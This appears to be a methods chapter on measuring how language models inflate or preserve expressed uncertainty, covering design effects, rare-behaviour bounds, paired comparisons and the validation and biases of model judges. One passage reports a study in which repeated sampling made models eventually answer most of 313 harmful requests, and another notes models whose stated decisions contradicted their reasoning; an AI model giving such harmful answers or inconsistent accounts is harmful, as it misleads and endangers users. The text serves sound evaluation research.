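Evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt, and these are not independent. If a source sentence is easy to exaggerate, a model will probably exaggerate it more than once. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of responses per prompt and r is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With 200 prompts, 5 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 1,000 responses are then worth about 333 independent ones, and the margin for a 40% rate is 5.3 points instead of 3.

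More responses to the same prompts would not help much. At this correlation, even unlimited responses to 200 prompts give no more precision than 400 independent responses, which have a margin of 4.8 points. If coding takes most of the effort, it is better to code one response to each of 1,000 prompts. Repeated responses are useful when prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know how much the model varies on the same prompt.

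Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used results from Anthropic's models to calculate how much related questions affect the standard error in three existing tests. In DROP, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. In RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. Because the effect varies so much between tests, the correlation has to be estimated from the data rather than by a rule of thumb.

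Evaluators still often ignore the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of error of 3 points would then need to be between 5 and 7.5. The remedy, as with agreement figures, is to resample whole groups, which here means all the responses to one prompt. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, has a function for this.

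Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid the variation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. A model that inflates a particular sentence in 60% of its responses at the usual temperature might inflate it every time at temperature 0. The responses would look consistent, but the estimated rate could be wrong and the differences between prompts could grow.

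#### 4,900 summaries of 300 texts

Peters and Chin-Yee produced 4,900 summaries from only 200 abstracts and 100 full articles by summarising the same texts with different models, prompts and settings. They fixed the total in advance to keep the labelling manageable. If the 4,300 summaries of abstracts were spread evenly across the abstracts and had a correlation of 0.5 within each one, they would estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 380 independent summaries.

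Peters and Chin-Yee allowed for this with a random effect that gives each source text its own baseline odds of a generalised conclusion. This is much better than treating the summaries as independent. But the analysis still assumes that a given model shifts those odds equally for every abstract. If some abstracts are much easier to overgeneralise than others, the published intervals may still be too narrow.

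*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as a generalisation of Miller's formulas. It also notes that the analysis uses one figure for how similar the items in a group are, which is only an approximation when some groups are much more repetitive than others.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

A behaviour can occur even if a sample contains no cases of it. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent texts is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Zero cases in 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. More generally, when no cases are found, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. A model that made no serious errors in 300 texts could still make nearly 100 a day in a hospital that rewrites 10,000 reports daily.

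The limit is weaker if the texts are related. Suppose the 300 responses come from 60 prompts, and the model treats each prompt the same way every time. The evaluator then has only 60 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 5%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing one response per prompt can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5 7B had the same 1.6% rate with single responses but reached only 64% with repeated sampling.

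The 74% is the share of requests with at least one harmful response, not the share of responses that were harmful. It is also very sensitive to mistakes by the model judge that labelled the responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only harmless responses would still have at least one false alarm after 10,000 tries.

To estimate the rate of harmful responses more cheaply, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations so that it produced harmful responses more often, sampled from this altered version and then corrected for the change:

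estimated rate = average of [h × P(response from original) / P(response from altered)],

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate is then (100 / 500) / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and the method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. An evaluator could try it on rare certainty errors, such as turning "cannot exclude cancer" into a definite diagnosis. However, it requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of each response, so outsiders could use it only on models with downloadable weights. It estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that rate by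 several orders of magnitude.

### Samples with extra hedges

A random sample of reports may contain few hedged sentences, so researchers often enrich the sample by selecting more of them. This makes the average rate in the sample differ from the rate in the corpus. Suppose a model inflates 40% of hedged sentences and 10% of unhedged ones:

| | Hedged sentences | Unhedged sentences | Average inflation rate |
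|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched sample | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Corpus | 10% | 90% | 13% |

The corpus rate is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 10% = 13%. An evaluator who reported 25% as the rate for ordinary reports would overstate it by nearly a factor of two.

With the right weights, enrichment makes the corpus rate estimate only slightly less precise. If each half of the sample has 500 sentences, the margin of error for that rate is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.1 for a random sample of 1,000. The margin for hedged sentences is 4.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the random sample, which would contain only about 100 of them.

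Calculating the weights requires knowing how common hedged sentences are, and counting keyword matches can give the wrong answer. Lacy and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of matches by precision divided by recall. Suppose a search flags 5% of sentences. If 80% of those are hedged (precision) and the search finds half of all hedged sentences (recall), the true share is 5% × 0.8 / 0.5 = 8%. An evaluator who needs only the corpus rate can avoid this correction by taking random samples of both the flagged and unflagged sentences and weighting each sample's result by the size of its group, which is known exactly from the search.

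#### What the published rates describe

Belem and colleagues filled half of their X-ray sample with uncertain sentences, so their overall distortion rates do not apply to X-ray reports in general. They also give separate results for uncertain and certain sentences, which a hospital could weight by the share of each type in its own reports to estimate its overall rate. For their whole-report test, they kept only reports with at least one uncertain sentence, so even the low rate of 2% to 5% may be higher than the rate across all reports.

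Du and colleagues enriched their clinical benchmark more heavily. They excluded documents with fewer than two of their five levels of certainty and gave priority to those with the most levels. They also took 200 documents of each type, however common that type is in practice. This is a sensible way to test all five levels, but the finding that models stated 38% to 45% of the retained conditions as definite is based on conditions with a listed cue in unusually varied documents.

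A larger sample chosen in the same way would not fix this. With about 4,000 retained conditions per model and task, the random error is already under 2 points, even with a correlation of 0.2 between conditions in the same document. It could help to weight the results at each level by how common that level is in the full collection of 2.6 million notes, which the researchers' cue-finding program could count. The weights would not correct for other differences, such as the greater length of documents that cover many levels.

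The mix of sources also affects the result when researchers don't deliberately enrich the sample. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of 200 abstracts contained 33 more generalised conclusions than the abstracts did, 30 from medical abstracts and 3 from general science abstracts. Science had less room for an increase because 88 of its 100 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so the difference does not show that the model summarised science more faithfully. The net increase was 16.5% of all the abstracts but 30% of the medical ones, so a different mix of journals would have changed the overall figure.

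### Comparing models on the same texts

Two models are easier to compare if they rewrite the same texts, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each text and using those differences to find the margin of error. In this made-up example, models X and Y rewrite the same 1,000 sentences:

| | Y inflates | Y does not |
|---|---|---|
| X inflates | 262 | 138 |
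| X does not | 98 | 502 |

X inflates 40% of the sentences and Y 36%. If an evaluator treated these as rates from separate samples, the difference would be 4 points with a margin of 4.3, so it could be due to chance. The paired calculation uses only the 236 sentences on which the models differ:

standard error = √(138 + 98 − (138 − 98)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0153.

The margin falls to 3 points, which is enough to conclude that X inflates more often than Y. The gain depends on how often the models err on the same texts, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5 in this example.

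This matters for small differences in published results, such as the 1.8-point gap that Belem and colleagues found between GPT-5.4 and its smallest version in news rewriting. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points, so the gap is not evidence that the larger model is worse. The 19-point gap between the smallest and largest Claude models is too large to be due to chance.

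Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five models form 10 pairs, and if none of the models differed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false difference. *evalci* runs every pairwise comparison and adjusts for their number, so that a user cannot report only the most striking pair.

The evaluator should also check beforehand whether the sample is large enough to detect a difference that matters. With the variation in the table, an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference requires about 1,150 sentences, and a 2-point difference requires about 4,600. If the budget allows only 300, the evaluator should plan to detect only large differences and avoid describing models as equal when no difference is found.

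### Different prompts, domains and languages

A margin of error calculated from many source texts does not include the variation caused by changing the prompt. On the same 100 medical abstracts, the accuracy prompt that Peters and Chin-Yee used nearly doubled DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions, and a prompt to work step by step raised it from 46 to 68. Both increases are larger than many differences between models.

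An evaluation that uses a single prompt samples only one wording. Suppose a model's rate varies across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one wording, this variation alone gives a standard error of 10 points, no matter how many texts the model rewrites. Using four randomly chosen wordings reduces it to 5 points, and using sixteen reduces it to 2.5. The evaluator can divide the texts among the wordings, so adding wordings needn't increase the amount of coding. If users always see one fixed prompt, as in a hospital's own software, the evaluator needs to test only that prompt.

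Domains are harder to sample. Belem and colleagues tested science and radiology, and every model distorted the scientific sentences more often than the radiology ones. Two domains give little basis for predicting how models would handle legal or financial texts. They also tested only English, and they note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages.

Translating the same texts into several languages is a good way to compare languages, but it gives less information about the overall rate than the same number of unrelated texts would. Miller analysed MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the shared problems raised the standard error by 88%, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. When measuring certainty, someone would also need to check the translations before giving them to the model, because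 a translator might strengthen or weaken a hedge.

An evaluator who wants one overall figure should weight each domain and language by how often people use it. If the aim is to find where a model does badly, it is more useful to code an equal number of texts from each and report their results separately.

### From test prompts to real use

Researchers disagree about what a margin of error means when the texts are not a random sample. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. Lacy and colleagues argue that calculating sampling error for a non-random sample makes no sense, because nobody knows what population it represents.

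Peters and Chin-Yee's sample shows why both views have some merit. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight leading journals, working backwards from December 2023. The margin gives a reasonable idea of how much the results might change with other abstracts from the same journals and period, but not with conference papers, preprints or articles in less selective journals. Miller's calculation is worth reporting, but the evaluator should state which population of texts the margin applies to and not call it the margin for science summaries in general.

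Sampling real requests comes closest to randomly sampling real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests that developers build test sets from past usage or run small trials before release. For uncertainty preservation, the developer would identify requests to summarise, simplify or paraphrase a text and draw a random sample of them. Real requests may differ from test prompts in ways that affect certainty. For example, a user might paste in half a report, ask for "just the bottom line" or request a third rewrite of an earlier answer.

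Usage records cover only people who already use the product, and they may change after a new model or feature arrives. Privacy rules may also keep medical texts out of the sample, although a lost hedge could do the most harm in texts like these. A developer could add a separate set of medical reports from a hospital that has permission to share them, and weight the results by the number of medical requests.

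Searching for prompts that make a model fail cannot replace such a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and miss others because it tried the wrong prompts. It proposes measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour and using the riskiest prompts to predict what will happen across many more. The prediction still depends on the test prompts resembling later ones, so a developer should keep coding a small random sample of requests after release and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

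## Do language models code these texts as well as people do?

Coding thousands of texts by hand takes weeks, so many of the studies described so far used a model judge for at least part of the work. Researchers have three main ways to check whether a judge codes as well as people do. They compare its labels with reference labels, correlate its ratings with readers' average ratings, or test whether it agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

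Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with majority labels, so a model judge's agreement with those labels means little until we know how often a person would agree with them on the same texts. Suppose a judge gives the same label as the majority of five clinicians on 80% of texts. That is a good result if a sixth clinician would also match the majority on 80%, and a poor one if the sixth clinician would match it on 95%.

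### Comparing a judge with each coder

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test for comparing a language model with people. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one person, say Anna, and keep the other people's labels for comparison.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the others who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as Anna.
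3. Calculate how often the judge matched the others at least as well as Anna did, and how often Anna matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than Anna's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

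Suppose Anna and two colleagues label 100 paraphrases as inflated or not. The judge matches the colleagues better than Anna does on 10 paraphrases, Anna matches them better on 12, and they tie on 78. The judge therefore does at least as well as Anna on 88% of the paraphrases, and Anna does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.15 (p = 0.003) but not with an allowance of 0.05 (p = 0.26). Passing therefore means the judge is not much worse than a person, and the researcher decides how much worse is acceptable.

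Ties make the test too easy to pass when a fault is rare. If 5 of 100 paraphrases are inflated and all three people label every paraphrase correctly, a judge that never reports inflation ties with each person on 95 texts and loses on 5. With an allowance of 0.15, it would still win against all three people. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for imbalanced labels, which evaluators of uncertainty preservation will often need.

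On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting techniques. This count is generous, because up to 24 combinations of model and technique could have passed on each dataset.

Omar and colleagues revised the test for projects in which different people label different texts, as in the online study by Belem and colleagues. They draw at least three human labels for each text and calculate alpha, then replace one label per text with the judge's and calculate alpha again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the texts. By default, the judge passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the resamples. If alpha among the people is 0.60, it must stay above 0.56 after the swap. The judge that never reports inflation would fail this version, because the swap would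 lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

When prompted to reason step by step, 18 models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings. The figure rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so success on one task is weak evidence that a model will succeed on another.

### How well does a judge hear certainty?

To compare their judge with the average reader, Belem and colleagues correlated each of the 129 participants' ratings with the mean ratings of the others, and then did the same for the judge. The judge's rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average participant. The judge also agreed with individual participants about as well as they agreed with each other. Participants' correlations varied a lot, though (a standard deviation of 0.19), so perhaps a quarter of participants matched the consensus more closely than the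 judge did.

Part of the judge's advantage arises because each reader's ratings contain personal deviations. At the single-reader reliability of 0.25 used earlier, one reader's ratings have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with the part that all readers share. Suppose a judge has no random deviations, and half the variance in its ratings comes from the shared part and half from sentence length, which has nothing to do with certainty. Its ratings would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the shared part, so it would beat the typical reader despite its length bias. Averaging over more readers would cancel out their deviations, but running the judge again would reproduce its bias.

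Comparing the judge with a group is therefore fairer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, correlations of 0.47 and 0.34 imply that the judge is about as informative as the average of two or three participants. This rough estimate suggests that the judge is very useful for labelling thousands of rewrites but much less reliable than the 11 or so people who rated each pair.

The average participant is also an easy standard to match. The small three-level classifier almost matches it, although it missed most of the changes the judge found in X-ray paraphrases. The judge's correlation with the consensus was 0.16 higher than the classifier's (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25), which puts the classifier's at about 0.31.

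### How well does a judge code replies to pushback?

Alnasser and colleagues had one expert label 320 replies and a second expert label 100 of them independently. Their main judge, Llama 3.3, received the same codebook.

| | Judge and first expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Who kept the authority | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How the model treated the user | 0.72 | 0.69 |
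| What support it offered | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whether it apologised | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did, or better. On this evidence alone, the judge would look like a good substitute for a second expert on every layer.

On the claim layer, the two experts chose the same outcome (kept, softened, dropped or replaced) for 69 of the 100 replies, but the judge matched them on only 31 of these (44.9%). On the other layers, it matched the experts' shared label 84% to 96% of the time. A good coder should do especially well on cases that two experts find clear, so the judge made different mistakes from the experts, even though the kappas were almost the same.

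The judge did much better at separating claims that survived (kept or softened) from claims that did not, and its agreement with the experts' shared label rose to 85.2%. The finding that models kept or softened their claims in 83% of replies is therefore fairly secure. The finding that they softened 18.4% is much less secure, and softening is the outcome most relevant to uncertainty.

The 44.9% is also hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% match with the first expert across all 320 replies. Even if the judge matched the first expert every time the experts disagreed, it could have matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100 shared replies, so it must have matched on at least 75% of the other 220. Anyone who reuses this judge should find out why it did so much worse on those 100 replies.

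### Do people and models disagree about the same texts?

A judge could match people's overall level of agreement and still fail on different texts than people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested for this with yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies, on concepts ranging from negative campaigning to emotive rhetoric. For each study, the three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 random texts with the same codebook.

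| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and models, without the oldest model | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Chance that two random models disagree, where the people were unanimous | 8% | 9% |
| Chance that two random models disagree, where the people were split | 25% | 24% |

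The models agreed with people less on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as often on texts that had divided the people as on texts that had not. When the three people split two to one, the models matched the majority about two thirds of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the three people's answers at random.

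Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks. To test this, they rewrote the codebook for one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the people and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The people's gain may be exaggerated, because they had written the new rules and already coded the same texts once. The models had no memory of any earlier coding, so their improvement is better evidence that the new rules helped. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

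The study also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. The workers coded only 20 texts per task, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them. A model may well be a better choice than inexpensive online coders.

### Should human labels take priority?

When a human and a model disagree, Nakamura and colleagues recommend going back to the text and the codebook rather than presuming that the human is right. They propose reporting a range of results for texts that remain ambiguous.

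People and models may share the same errors. Suppose a report describes findings as "not inconsistent with pneumonia", and some people and some models miss one of the negatives. Both groups would then disagree among themselves about the phrase even though its meaning is clear, so such disagreement doesn't prove that a text is ambiguous. Shared bias can also lead people and models to agree on the wrong label. If both take fluent prose for confident prose, comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake.

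Nakamura and colleagues partly address this by comparing their own labels with the original coders' labels for three of the studies and with subject experts' labels for two. They found no systematic sign that the coders and experts disagreed with them more than they disagreed with each other. Experts should be less prone to a novice's misreadings, but they could still share a bias from ordinary reading habits.

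A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other also proves little when people hardly agree. For emotive rhetoric, alpha among the three researchers was −0.02, so a judge that answered at random would have agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2, and the online ratings of certainty, at about 0.25, are only just above that.

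The human standard in the political science tasks was also lower than it could have been. The researchers ran no training or pilot round, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that suits language models. The main findings held for three papers with more detailed original codebooks. But matching an untrained coder who uses a reconstructed codebook is a weaker result than matching a trained coder, and evaluators who can afford a trained team shouldn't treat the two as the same.

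Random noise may explain some of the results too. On the tasks with lower agreement, the models agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. The models may be more consistent than individual people, which could produce this result even if the models understood the texts no better.

Nakamura and colleagues are right that a mismatch between human and model codes does not show which is wrong. For a code based on explicit wording, such as whether a reply contains an apology, a careful model judge can correct a careless person. Expressed certainty, however, is how sure a text sounds to its readers. If most clinicians read a diagnosis in a summary as firm and the judge codes it as tentative, the evaluator wanted to predict the clinicians' reading. Models sometimes interpret text differently from people, as in the earlier study of generic sentences, where both models took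 the sentences to apply more widely than laypeople did. Human readings should therefore take priority when coding expressed certainty, provided they come from attentive members of the intended audience.

### Tasks where models fall short

The political science results are more favourable to models than some earlier work. Nakamura and colleagues cite Halterman and Keith, who found that models can struggle with codebooks for complex concepts that researchers have defined for their own purposes. They included one such concept among their 14 tasks as a hard case: "climate securitisation", a specialist term from international relations that is probably rare in training data. One task cannot settle whether models handle such concepts well, especially since fewer than 14% of its texts were positive. "Certainty inflation" is also a term that researchers have defined for themselves, so evaluators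 should not assume that a model will follow their definition instead of its everyday meaning.

Marston and colleagues tested 46 models on 150 invented interviews in which people in refugee camps described needs that aid had not met. The models assigned each interview to a category such as food, medical treatment or physical safety. Several did this about as reliably as experienced human coders. But even good models varied in how well they recognised discrimination, threats to safety and needs that the speaker expressed only indirectly. Models that judge certainty may have similar trouble, because writers often convey doubt without an obvious hedge. Marston and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant error review, which found that a model confused hypothetical events with events the speaker had experienced.

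Two features of the study may favour the models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews from the researchers' outlines, so the language may be easier for models to code than real speech. KoboToolbox, the organisation behind the study, has built its own AI coding feature, but it disclosed this interest and reported results for all 46 models.

Models did much worse at judging the quality of research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. The estimate for researchers was 77%.

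The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The estimate for researchers is indirect, because often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where a researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The researchers also discussed the proposals in pairs and then revised their scores, which the models did not do. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

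The models' errors were partly systematic. Each proposal was written in response to a question, and the scoring guide told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models often did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

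Judging certainty is probably easier than judging research proposals, because most of the evidence is in the wording, while a proposal's value depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. Even so, a highly capable model can be a poor judge, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance on this benchmark despite leading on general tests of AI agents.

### Validating a judge for a new use

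A validation result applies only to the construct, texts, readers and judge in the study. Belem and colleagues' result, for example, doesn't show that the same judge can detect a change in scope or decide whether an answer with no source sounds too sure.

For a new construct, the evaluator should first have at least three of the intended readers independently label about 100 texts using the frozen codebook. If their alpha is below 0.2, the readers agree too little for any judge to reproduce their shared judgement, and the evaluator should first improve the codebook or collect more readings of each text. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare the judge's labels with the readers' labels on the same texts. In simulations and on real data, Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts were often enough for this comparison.

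The claim outcomes in Alnasser and colleagues' study show that an overall pass is not enough. The evaluator should also look separately at texts on which all the human coders agreed, and read every case the judge got wrong. The evaluator should check results for each category too, with extra texts for rare categories, as when checking agreement between human coders. A very simple rule, such as always giving the most common label or counting hedges, is also worth scoring, because the test was too easy if the rule does as well as the judge.

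Validating a judge for a new domain requires readers from that domain. Belem and colleagues did not recruit their online participants as clinicians, so a hospital that wants to know how doctors will read its summaries should validate the judge against doctors. If patients will also read the summaries, the hospital should test the judge against patients separately, because a judge can pass a test on a mixed group without matching the smaller group within it.

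Changing the judge model requires a new test, even if the prompt stays the same, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. The two small models, for example, did worse with a clearer codebook. Repeating the test takes little extra work because the evaluator can reuse the human labels. If the prompt needs changing, the evaluator should tune it on texts that aren't in the test, as when revising a codebook.

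The judge also has to code every compared model's output accurately, because good overall agreement with human labels can hide poor agreement on some models, as it did for Elkins and Chun's agree-or-disagree score. The evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of a new model's outputs before trusting the judge's score for that model.

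## What errors do automatic coders make on hedged text?

A judge can rank models in the wrong order if it codes some models' outputs less accurately than others'. Suppose model X inflates 20% of its claims and model Y inflates 30%. If the judge misses 10% of the inflated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, whichever model wrote them, it reports 26% for X and 34% for Y, so Y still looks worse. Now suppose something in Y's style makes the judge miss half of Y's inflated claims. Y's measured rate falls to 22%, and Y looks better than X. Coding more texts would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

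Systematic errors therefore matter more than random ones, especially when they depend on something that differs between models, such as hedging or answer length.

### Correct answers that contain hedges

Hedging alone can reverse a judge model's ranking of two systems. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for testing whether judges mark answers down for sounding unsure. In one experiment, Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's answers reduced that figure to 22.8%, although the facts in them had not changed.

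The main test used 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a plain version, a hedged version and one with added confidence. Judges received a reference answer and had to decide whether each answer was correct. These are the results for answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 87.2% |
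| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 67.9% / 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 85.3% / 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 88.6% |

Adding a hedge made four of the five judges more likely to call an answer wrong. This raised their accuracy on wrong answers, so a test set with many wrong answers would have hidden the problem. People showed almost no such tendency, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. With only 100 answers, a drop in accuracy of a few points could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

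Whether a judge is wrong to penalize a hedge depends on what the evaluator asked it to assess. For example, one EMBER answer hedges the claim that 53 is the first prime number after 50. A judge assessing correctness should accept the answer, but a judge assessing overall quality could reasonably mark it down because the hedge is unnecessary.

Newer judges seem to do better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) tested three of them on 500 pairs in which the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one sounded confident. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. It is hard to say how many of the remaining errors came from the wording without results for the same pairs before editing. A warning about assertive phrasing raised the two weaker judges' accuracy to about 96%, which suggests that wording caused some of their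 errors. But the hedged answer was always correct in this test, so the warning could also have helped by making the judges favour hedges indiscriminately. Pairs with a confident correct answer would separate the two explanations.

The same judges were much less accurate when the wrong answer cited a made-up study and the correct one cited nothing. Claude's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma's was 51.0%, which is about chance. A judge that ignores words like "definitely" may still be misled by a made-up citation such as "according to a 2025 study".

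A judge can also penalize hedges more when it is rating quality. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), model judges gave hedged job interview answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. A judge asked which of two summaries is "better" may therefore prefer the one that dropped the radiologist's "could".

### Classifiers that run out of scale

A tool built to measure certainty can have the opposite problem, where its score barely changes when a text becomes more certain. Belem and colleagues tried small classifiers on findings they had deliberately edited. One finding "suggested the importance" of the liver in a disease, and a classifier gave it a 0.997 probability of being certain, which left almost no room for an increase. The edited version said that the findings "strongly support" this, and the probability rose to only 0.999.

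The effect on a whole dataset is lopsided. For another classifier, Belem and colleagues scored each text as

certainty = P(certain) − P(uncertain),

which runs from −1 to 1. Lowering the certainty of a finding reduced the median score by 1.03, but raising it increased the median by only 0.04. On edits like these, a model that inflated and deflated claims equally often would seem to lean heavily towards caution.

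Replacing the classifier with a language model didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 nano rated each text separately on a scale from 0 to 1, it often gave the original and the edited version the same score.

### Hedges counted as agreement

Simple proxies cause a different kind of error because they force hedged text into categories that don't allow for hedging. In the agree-or-disagree format that Elkins and Chun tested, a model that disagreed with the statement that a man "should not rob the store" counted as endorsing the robbery, even though someone can reject a prohibition without recommending the act.

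The 39 false endorsements out of 102 mentioned earlier are an error rate of 38.2%. The rate was 26 of 57 (45.6%) when the proposal combined a goal with a condition, such as "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", and 0 of 9 when it simply recommended the action. The proxy hardly ever erred the other way. Elkins and Chun deliberately coded more of the negated proposals, so the 38.2% describes their sample and not all the responses in the study.

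Hedging and permission explain only a minority of these errors. In 25 of the 39 cases, the model's reasoning was against the action, so its stated decision contradicted its explanation. Another 8 responses were uncertain, 5 were refusals and 1 treated the action as permissible. But coders labelled only 12 responses in the whole sample as uncertain, so the proxy misclassified two thirds of them as endorsements.

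A model judge with all five categories available made a similar mistake. GPT-4o mini matched the human labels on 81.3% of responses. Its F1 was about 0.88 for both "supports" and "opposes", but it got nothing right in the other three categories, so its average F1 across the five was (0.878 + 0.877 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.351. Overall agreement was high only because those three categories were rare.

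Word lists also miscount hedges. van Nuenen and Sachdeva count "may" and any word beginning with "appear" as hedges. Such a list would count "may" in "visitors may leave at noon", which grants permission, and "appeared" in "the rash appeared on Tuesday". Their program also ignores a marker if a negative comes up to three words before it, so that "not clearly" does not count as confidence. But in "there is no doubt this clearly helps", the word "no" would cancel "clearly", and a very confident sentence would score as neutral.

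### Order, length and family

The order of two texts can affect how a judge compares them. Yin and colleagues showed three judges 500 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, and the judges gave the same verdict only 80% to 87% of the time. Warning the judges about order made two of them more consistent but slightly reduced Claude's consistency, from 87.4% to 85.6%. Asking twice with the order swapped is safer than a warning because it reveals conflicting verdicts.

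How an evaluator handles a judge's contradictory verdicts can still favour one model. In news rewriting, the judge that Belem and colleagues used contradicted itself on 10% of GPT-5.4 nano's sentences and 18% of those by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3. Counting every contradiction as "no difference" can therefore hide more errors by Gemini and Llama. The judge also tended to examine the second text more thoroughly and sometimes detected hedges there that it had missed in the first. If the source always came second, the judge would find more of the source's hedges than the rewrite's, and the results would exaggerate how much the rewrites inflate certainty.

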